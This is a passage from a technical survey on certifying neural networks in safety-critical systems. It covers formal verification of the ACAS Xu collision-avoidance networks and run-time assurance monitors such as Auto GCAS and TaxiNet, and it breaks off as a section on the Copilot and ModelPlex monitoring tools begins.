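The derivation doesn't depend on how channel A works, so A could be a neural network, provided that someone can establish how often it fails. Rushby proposed this arrangement for aircraft and cars in 2018. The monitor's rules could come from aviation handbooks or California's driving code, and companies across an industry could write them together and update them after any incident. In a lane-keeping car, the network would have to find the lane, while the monitor would only check that nothing is in the way.

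Rushby says that such monitors "would surely have prevented" three fatal crashes. In one, a Tesla failed to detect a truck crossing its path, and in another, an Uber test car failed to detect a woman crossing the road with a bike. "Surely" is too strong, because in both cases the hard part was detecting the obstacle. If the monitor uses the same cameras as the network, it may miss what the network missed, and M₁ becomes large. If it has its own neural network to recognise obstacles, it is no longer simple enough to be possibly perfect, and the assessor is back to multiplying two failure rates. A simpler sensor that brakes for anything ahead would avoid this problem but could cause many false alarms.

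pA is also hard to establish for a neural network. Littlewood and Rushby require tests in which each kind of demand occurs as often as in real use, and a reliable way to tell whether the channel responded correctly. Suppose a network fails on one demand in 10,000 on dry roads, where its developers tested it, and on one in 100 in snow. If 5% of real demands occur in snow, the true pA is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times the tested value, and the bound for the whole system rises by the same factor. Retraining also changes pA, so the developers have to measure it again. The case for the monitor can stay the same if the monitor and its rules have not changed.

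Rushby's other idea is to have a second learned system check whether each input resembles the training data. He had no evidence that this works, and the two-channel theorem can't support it, because the second system has no specification that could be used to prove it perfect.

Both ideas also need a safe response to an alarm. A reactor can shut down and a car can often brake, but an aircraft in flight needs another controller that can take over from the network.

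## ACAS Xu: proofs about a collision-avoidance neural network

Engineers can also try to prove properties of a neural network instead of measuring how often it fails. Researchers have done this most often with a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's standard algorithms, given in EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), use lookup tables, not neural networks.

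ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories each second for the aircraft that carries it, the "ownship". The options are a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

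The designers calculated in advance the expected penalty for each advisory in a huge number of states. In flight, the system finds the nearest state in a table and picks the advisory with the lowest penalty. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables for horizontal turns, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB, for a total of 4.7 GB. A current flight management computer may have only 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

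To save memory, researchers trained neural networks to imitate the tables. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 of them, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and gives a score for each advisory. It has 300 neurons in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Together, the networks need less than 3 MB.

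A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also produces outputs for all the states in between. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this can't rule out faults at inputs nobody tried.

### Two neurons by hand

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, using fixed weights, and then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum with zero. Solvers handle linear constraints well, and a ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so it can be split into two linear cases. The neuron is active and outputs z if z is positive, and it is inactive and outputs zero if z is negative.

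Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x and two neurons, p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x). The output is y = p + q. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. The solver looks for a counterexample, an x in that range with y above 1, and the property holds if every case rules one out:

| Neuron p | Neuron q | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
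| Active | Inactive | x ≥ 0 and y = x, so y ≤ 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x ≤ 0 and y = −x, so y ≤ 1 |
| Active | Active | x = 0, so y = 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0, so y = 0 |

The number of cases doubles with each neuron, so two neurons give four cases and 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

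Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases, partly by narrowing the range of each variable as it goes. Once the solver assumes that x is at least zero, −x can't be positive, so q must be zero and needs no split of its own. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

Reluplex also delays splitting by letting a neuron's output temporarily disagree with its input. Suppose the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y of at least 0.5. The solver starts with every variable at zero and raises y to 0.5. Because y = p + q, it then raises p to 0.5. Now p is wrong, since its input x is still zero, so the solver raises x to 0.5 as well. q's input, −x, is now −0.5, so q = 0 is correct. Every constraint now holds, and the solver has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting. It splits a neuron only after repairing it five times.

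### Ten properties of the prototype networks

Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties, each for between one and 45 of the networks:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 |
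| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 11 |
| 5. With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advisory is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | Proved | 83 |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
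| 8. With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |

In 2017 this was a large advance. General-purpose solvers were given four hours for each of eight much simpler problems about two of the networks, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real disagreement with the tables, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

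Boniol and colleagues later checked the same properties on exact compressed copies of the tables, and four of the ten failed for at least one table. Property 5, for example, fails if the previous advisory was a right turn. Katz and colleagues had proved it for only one of the 45 networks, so their result was correct but provided little evidence about the complete system. When a property fails on the reference tables, a person has to decide whether the tables or the property is wrong, because a solver can't.

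### From 300 neurons to image classifiers

Newer verifiers rely mainly on straight-line bounds. In the two-neuron example, p and q each lie between 0 and 1, but adding those ranges shows only that y is at most 2. The line (z + 1)/2 gives a better bound, because max(0, z) never rises above it when z is between −1 and 1. So p is at most (x + 1)/2 and q is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels the x's and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting into cases.

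If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits a neuron into two cases and computes tighter bounds for each. Graphics processors can handle many of these cases at once. The tool α,β-CROWN works this way, and it won VNN-COMP 2026, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that it can verify convolutional networks, which process images, and transformers, the type of network behind language models.

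Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems in 2025. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the problems, alongside large image classifiers. The time limits for the problems in a set can total at most six hours, while Reluplex needed 50 hours for property 6 alone. A team loses as many points for one wrong answer as it earns for 15 correct ones. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural-network verification as an open problem.

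### Turning back into the intruder's path

Properties 3 and 4 guarantee a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but not that the turn comes early enough or that the next advisory won't reverse it. The 40 m braking rule had a similar weakness, because passing the check at one reading did not ensure that the vehicle could still stop at the next. A proof that the aircraft stay apart must cover the whole encounter.

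Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this under generous assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Their program starts from every near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and works backwards one second at a time. At each step it keeps only the earlier positions from which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the near-collision. If it reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system isn't yet active, it has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a near-collision.

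The program rounds the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. It usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, a faster intruder came up from behind while the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned the ownship back into it. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

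Random simulation finds few such cases. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, there were on average 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. When the vertical separation shrank during the encounter, there was about one collision per 14 batches of 1.5 million. The collisions at equal altitude typically involved a slow ownship, averaging 133 feet per second, and a fast intruder, averaging 998 feet per second.

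Bak and Tran proved safety for part of the speed range, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Their program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no way for a collision to occur. But even the low end of that range, about 1,100 km/h, is faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof also applies only if the aircraft rounds the networks' inputs the same way the program did. At 964 feet per second, the program found a case in which aircraft using the original networks collide.

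These networks were early prototypes, and Bak and Tran did not run the same analysis on the tables. Their result shows that the networks had serious faults that proofs about single advisories had not revealed, but not that the standard system has those faults.

### When 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000

Verifiers usually assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Rounding errors in a real network are usually tiny, but if two advisories have almost the same score, a tiny error can change which one the system chooses. A property that holds in exact arithmetic can therefore fail in the program on the aircraft. For a similar reason, Airbus uses a separate analyser to bound rounding errors in its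 flight software.

The solver's own calculations can also be wrong, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Reluplex measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Reluplex also doesn't produce proofs that another program could check, which they left to future work, so its results are weaker evidence than the machine-checked proofs behind the Paris Métro.

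The competition's organisers have also had trouble with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification but fell within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could get credit for refuting a property that another had correctly proved. In 2026 the inputs of a counterexample had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers recomputed the outputs with one fixed version of the software. If an output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not count the result against a rival that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct.

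*Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes avoiding the problem for ACAS Xu by rounding the inputs to a grid and running the network on every grid point. This tests the network's actual arithmetic, provided the aircraft's computer rounds in the same way. The method is practical only for networks with few inputs. Five inputs with 40 values each make about 100 million combinations, which a computer can run through, but even a small camera image has thousands of inputs.

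### Falling back on the tables

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues combine proof with a runtime check in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They use the tables as the specification because the tables are part of the standard, and they use proof to find where a network follows them.

The developers divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. For each box, a verifier works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside. The box passes if each of these advisories also appears at one of the corners. If the corners contain only "weak left" and "strong left", for example, the network may give either, but a single point with "clear of conflict" makes the box fail. The developers store the failed boxes along with the matching part of the table. In flight, a runtime check switches the system from the network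 to the table whenever the current state is in a stored box. The stored entries serve as a trusted backup, as in run-time assurance, except that the boxes that trigger the switch are determined before the flight.

A fast verifier checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower solvers, including Reluplex, spent another 48 to 63 hours on the ones it couldn't decide. To make the verification feasible, Damour and colleagues considered only aircraft at the same altitude and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, which reduced the number of boxes from 36.8 million to 304,000. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advisories. But the proof doesn't cover other speeds, and most collisions in Bak and Tran's simulations involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder.

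According to Christensen and colleagues, the two best designs agreed with the tables 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The networks took up 122 MB and 218 MB, and the stored parts of the tables only 162 kB and 39 kB. Damour and colleagues themselves report an even smaller figure for the stored parts, about 4 kB of failed boxes for each design. The network sizes are hard to explain, because Boniol and colleagues calculate 53 kB for a single network of the same shape as those in the 122 MB design, and 45 of those would need only 2.4 MB.

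An agreement rate of 95% can also hide errors where they matter most, in the states that call for a turn, because most states don't. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the original 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" states, but in only 57% to 70% of the states that call for a turn. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, such as a strong turn in place of a weak one. The hybrid doesn't depend on mismatches being harmless, since it sends every failed box to the table.

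Christensen and colleagues published an open version in 2026 for two simplified systems, one that gives horizontal advisories and one that gives vertical ones. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the table entry wherever a network was wrong:

| System | Grid points where the network is right | Networks | Stored table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
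| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

In the vertical system, the 2.23% of states that the networks get wrong take up more than 99% of the memory. The guarantee is also narrower than in the 2021 design, because it covers only the grid points, whereas Damour and colleagues' boxes include the points in between. The system therefore has to round each state to the nearest grid point. Christensen and colleagues warn against using their sizes to predict those of a real system. They estimate that each part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

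ACAS Xu may not need the networks. Boniol and colleagues compressed each table into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the input bits, with repeated patterns stored only once. The five diagrams need about 12 MB in total and give the same advisory as the tables for every state, so using them avoids having to prove that a network matches the tables. They work only for a single intruder, because they store the winning advisory but not the costs, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders.

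### A pedestrian labelled as a statue

All of these designs depend on a table that gives the right answer for every state. A network that detects pedestrians in camera images has no such table, and a pedestrian, like Goodloe's Persian cat, is hard to specify. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems (2021)* lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges in certifying machine learning.

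Researchers often prove local robustness instead, meaning that no small change to a particular input alters the network's answer. For one ACAS Xu state, Katz and colleagues proved this for changes of up to 0.025 in each input and found a counterexample at 0.05. If an image classifier mislabels a picture, such a proof shows only that it gives every slight variation of that picture the same wrong label.

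Another approach is to specify how the network's output should behave over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, call the requirement that a car should detect pedestrians in front of it "useless for verification". They replace it with a precise rule: if the network classifies an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, its confidence must stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames. They generated a monitor from this rule and tested it in 100 simulated driving scenes made difficult by rain, fog, glare or obstructions. The network failed in 31 scenes, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures.

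In the other two, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this because it has the true label of every object, but a monitor in a real car would need a separate way of recognising pedestrians.

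## Auto GCAS and TaxiNet: switching to a trusted backup

In the hybrid ACAS Xu design, the trusted backup is a table that holds the right advisory for every state. Few systems have such a table, but a backup doesn't have to do the job well as long as it keeps the system safe. A fighter that levels its wings and climbs is no longer doing what its pilot wanted, but it won't hit the ground. Run-time assurance relies on this kind of backup. An untrusted function controls the system in normal operation, and a monitor switches control to the simpler, trusted backup when that function is about to violate a safety invariant.

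In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea of switching to a trusted backup to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and others proposed in 1998 for safely upgrading control software while it runs. In 2001 Lui Sha applied it to aerospace and called it "using simplicity to control complexity". A high-performance controller flies the aircraft while a high-assurance controller protects it.

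### The parts of the architecture

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269 in 2017 for drones with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. One of its worked examples is a system that prevents collisions with the ground:

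| Part | Task | In a ground-collision system |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal operation, without being trusted | The pilot |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other parts use them | Tests whether navigation data are plausible |
| Safety monitor | Decides when the backup must take over | Compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain |
| Switch | Passes on the commands of one function or the other | Takes control from the pilot |
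| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Rolls the wings level and pulls up |

The complex function can also be a neural network, or automotive software that lacks the development records required in aviation. The recovery function can be a human, as when a safety pilot takes over from an experimental autopilot.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 edition, describe a coverage rule. For every condition in which the complex function will operate, such as a particular speed, the designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or prohibit the complex function from operating in that condition.

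### Two things to prove

Suppose S is a set of states in which the invariant holds. Engineers have to prove two things about it:

- The backup never takes the system out of S.
- The monitor lets an untrusted command through only if the system will stay in S until the next decision.

If the system starts in S, it never leaves, by the same induction as in the braking example. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted function chooses its commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof therefore gets no harder as that function grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the function changes.

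The hard part is finding S. Engineers can calculate it in advance for a simple system, but often not for an aircraft, whose state has many dimensions. In each cycle, the monitor can instead predict the path the aircraft would follow if the backup took over after the next command. It allows the command if that path is safe and ends in a maneuver the aircraft can safely continue indefinitely, such as circling in clear air. The monitor therefore needs to predict only a few seconds ahead.

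The prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches. The software also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so a strict proof needs an extra margin to cover the path between them.

With this method, even the backup does not have to be trusted. The monitor accepts a command only after checking a recovery path that goes with it. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the aircraft can follow the old one to its end. The guarantee depends on the software that checks the paths and on its model of the aircraft.

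### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch has only two settings. The alternative is to change the untrusted command as little as safety requires. Engineers describe S by a function h of the state, which is positive inside S, zero at its edge and negative outside. A command is acceptable if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside S, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. If every state in S has a command that satisfies this condition and is within the actuators' limits, h is a control barrier function.

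For example, a spacecraft is d metres from another craft and closing at v m/s. Its thrusters can change its speed by up to 1 m/s every second. It needs v²/2 metres to stop, so we can use h = 2d − v². If a is the commanded acceleration towards the other craft, dh/dt = −2v − 2va. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

a ≤ (2d − v²)/(2v) − 1

At 2 m/s, the spacecraft may do anything while it is at least 6 m away. At 4 m it may coast but not accelerate, at 3 m it must brake at half thrust or more, and at 2 m it must brake at full thrust. Full braking always satisfies the condition, because it makes dh/dt zero.

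A switch that updates every 0.1 seconds would let this spacecraft accelerate at full thrust until it was 2.41 m away, then command full braking. Hobbs and colleagues note that such abrupt changes can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. Barrier functions give a smoother response, but the software must solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle to find the acceptable command closest to the requested one. In their simulations, the barrier functions were also slightly more cautious than the switch.

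The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, lets people run their own code on its robots over the internet. The staff don't have to verify the code, because a barrier-function filter corrects any command that would lead to a collision. In piloted aircraft, switching to one fixed manoeuvre instead has the advantage that pilots recognise it and know what to expect.

### Auto GCAS: the last moment to pull up

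In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed "two recover" three times. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The F-16 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

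Auto GCAS combines GPS with a digital terrain map, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, which developed it with the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now, and takes over when that path enters a safety buffer around the terrain. Predicting only the aircraft's current path would cause constant false alarms, because a fighter diving at a target is on course for the ground long before it is in danger. The manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, and it ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

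The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them with no protection.

To avoid this, the designers had to define a nuisance. They measured "time available", which is zero if the recovery starts so late that the aircraft just scrapes the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated the timing. The designers used the results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

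The system therefore has only a 1.5-second window to act. At 400 knots an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time, so the combined error in its position, the map and the predicted pull-up must be smaller than that. Pilots who fly low on purpose can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

The "do no harm" rules also leave gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A proof that an F-16 never hits the ground would have to exclude these cases.

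The U.S. Air Force reported that by autumn 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. From this record, the calculation used for airliners gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 560 fails, if real emergencies resemble the staged ones. Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98%. Either level of reliability would be far too low for a function whose failure alone destroys an airliner. But Auto GCAS acts only when the pilot has failed to, so even an imperfect system saves lives if it causes no crashes itself.

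The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in 2014 and had counted four saves by May 2016. Lockheed Martin later put the total at ten pilots and nine F-16s saved, in a post quoted by Defence Blog. The total may have risen since, because the system is still in use. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians servicing its components in March 2026. These are real rescues, a kind of evidence that can't come from proof or simulation. But a count of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it doesn't give a success rate.

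### TaxiNet: a camera that steers an aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing neural network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller then turns these estimates into steering commands. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

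The methods used on ACAS Xu are hard to apply here because image networks have so many inputs. A similar taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes images of 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 inputs. DO-178C is another obstacle, according to Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), because it requires evidence that software does nothing its requirements don't call for. Developers normally get this evidence by tracing code to requirements, but no line of a network's code corresponds to a requirement. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace and its partners built monitors around the network without changing it.

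Three of the monitors estimate the distance from the centreline independently of the network:

- The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS.
- A conventional vision program finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. The system uses it if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The last resort adds up readings from accelerometers. A constant error of just 0.01 m/s² would put this estimate off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 4.5 m after 30, so it can serve only briefly.

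A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then orders the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, slow down or halt, taking into account where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if ordered to halt now. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor tests whether the camera images resemble the training data, and its result helps determine when the aircraft may resume normal speed. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

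For the trials, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these as individual demonstrations and doesn't report the number of runs or a failure rate. The trials are good evidence that the architecture can catch a badly wrong network, but they don't show how often it would miss one.

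*Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that Boeing has since demonstrated a system that uses machine learning to taxi a Cessna Caravan automatically.

### Shields for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. Without safeguards, it will try dangerous actions as it learns which to avoid. A shield is a form of runtime enforcement that blocks dangerous actions during and after training.

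*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains how software computes a shield from a safety specification and a model of the environment. The software treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It first marks every state that violates the specification. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the program into a marked one, and repeats this step until no more states can be marked. The unmarked states serve as S, and the shield allows any action that is certain to lead to an unmarked state. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, and others replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

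When outcomes depend partly on chance, there may be no completely safe action. A probabilistic shield then blocks actions whose probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. One team wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and computed shields that look a limited number of steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues call the resulting programs the safest Atari-playing programs of the time.

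Large environments have too many states to analyse and store in advance. Software can instead analyse just the next few steps while it runs, but nobody can guarantee that it will finish in time, so this approach suits systems that can pause and wait. All of these guarantees also depend on the model of the environment. If the model leaves out something the environment can do, the shield may allow an action that leads to an accident.

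### Monitors that share the fault

The proof about S assumes that the monitor's estimate of the state is correct, but it may be wrong if the monitor shares a faulty sensor with the untrusted function.

TaxiNet's monitors use satellites, images and accelerometers, but they are not independent. The system uses the vision estimate to reset the GPS position, and starts the accelerometer estimate from whichever of the other two is better. If the vision program identified a seam in the concrete as the centreline, the error could spread to the other two estimates. If the program also shares a camera with the network, low sun could cause errors in both. The resets correct drift, so the engineers can't simply remove them. They would have to show that the system rejects a bad vision estimate before using it.

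Drones that avoid other aircraft have a similar problem, because many locate them from the positions they broadcast, which can be wrong or faked. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues describe the accepted remedy of confirming each broadcast with a second sensor. The two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in range and 200 feet in altitude. The drone may manoeuvre automatically only around confirmed aircraft. It must repeat the check every ten seconds, during which two aircraft closing at 600 knots get 1.7 nautical miles closer.

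In a worse failure, the inertial navigation system in Auto GCAS could wrongly report which way was up, and the recovery manoeuvre could then roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the integrity of its hardware and data, and does not act if those checks fail. Not acting prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot unprotected.

### Nowhere safe to go

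Some systems, such as Ariane 5, have no safe state they can reach, whereas a car can stop and an aircraft in flight can circle. An aircraft taking off eventually goes too fast to stop on the remaining runway, so halting is no longer safe. Taxiing is easier to protect because the aircraft can stop, although stopping on a runway obstructs other aircraft.

Designers sometimes have to settle for a backup that protects people but not the aircraft. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone meant to fly over unpopulated areas. Its backup ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted zone, which may well destroy the drone but keeps it away from people on the ground.

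Two hazards can also require different responses, as when an aircraft about to hit the ground has to climb towards another aircraft. One design, Auto ICAS, handles both dangers together and rules out any manoeuvre that would avoid one collision by causing the other. Hobbs and colleagues say that this gives better solutions but costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but they need some way to settle which takes priority. If avoiding the ground comes first, the aircraft may fly out of its permitted zone in the process.

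The system must also reach a safe state in time. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), by a group that included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, concluded that Simplex monitoring could keep machine-learning systems adequately safe, provided it detects and intercepts bad behaviour quickly enough. The time the backup needs includes delays in the sensors, software and actuators.

### Giving control back

After a recovery, the monitor needs a rule for when to return control to the untrusted function. The simplest rule is to do so as soon as the system is back inside the boundary, but the function may immediately cause the same problem again, making the system "chatter" between the two controllers. In the spacecraft example, the thrusters could alternate between full acceleration and full braking.

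In the mathematical model this is safe, because every command still has to pass the check. But real thrusters take time to reverse, and if the model omits that delay, each reversal uses up some of the margin. Switching can also make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Könighofer and colleagues cite one remedy for learned policies, letting the program choose only among controllers that engineers know to be safe however often it switches.

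Another answer is to keep the backup in control until the system meets a stricter condition. Auto GCAS continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, and some other systems wait for a person to reset them. The right condition depends on why the backup took over. A distracted pilot can resume control immediately, but an unconscious pilot may still be unable to fly when the flight path is clear.

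### The level of the monitor and the backup

DO-178C requires a monitor to meet the level set by the worst failure it guards against. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the other run-time assurance components must also meet that level, so the input manager, switch and backup for a Level A function must be Level A. Under the published standard, the safety assessment determines the level. Torens and colleagues cite a machine-learning design in which a Level C monitor supervises two dissimilar Level D components.

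Developers can supply evidence for these parts by testing the monitor's code or proving it correct, but this is easier than verifying the function they guard only if the parts are simpler. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for Auto GCAS, since the backup is a single manoeuvre. This is less clear for TaxiNet, because one monitor has to find a painted line in camera images, which is much of what the network does.

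ASTM expects that developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, and the proof about S supports this. But as with a reactor's two channels, the risk also depends on how often the complex function fails, so developers still need some evidence about that function. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. They also advise against using run-time assurance if a simple controller can do the job or engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, since it adds cost and parts that can fail.

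## Copilot and ModelPlex: monitors backed by proof

In run-time assurance, safety can depend on the monitor more than on the function it guards. A certifier therefore needs evidence that the monitor's code meets its specification and that the specification describes the right thing to watch. NASA's Copilot project has worked mostly on the code. ModelPlex, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University, derives the specification from a proof.

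### A thermostat in two languages

Copilot (unrelated to the coding assistants of the same name) is a language for writing monitors. An engineer defines streams, which are endless sequences with one value per time step, and states the conditions that should trigger an action. Copilot then generates a C program that the engineer links into the rest of the software. NASA uses it on experimental drones and rovers.

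*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses a thermostat as its example. A sensor supplies a number from 0 to 255, which the specification converts to a temperature between −50 °C and 100 °C. The heating turns on if the average of the last five temperatures is below 18 °C, and off if it is above 21 °C. The specification puts five readings of 19.5 °C at the front of the stream so that there are five values to average from the start.

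Because the stream is endless and memory is limited, the C program keeps only five temperatures in an array, with an index that marks the oldest. At each step it calculates the average and calls the heating functions if necessary. It then overwrites the oldest temperature with the new one and moves the index to the next place, returning to the first after the fifth. If the first reading is 150 (38.2 °C), the average rises from 19.5 °C to 23.2 °C and the heating turns off. A second reading of 95 (5.9 °C) lowers the average to 20.5 °C, and neither trigger fires.

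### Proving one translation at a time

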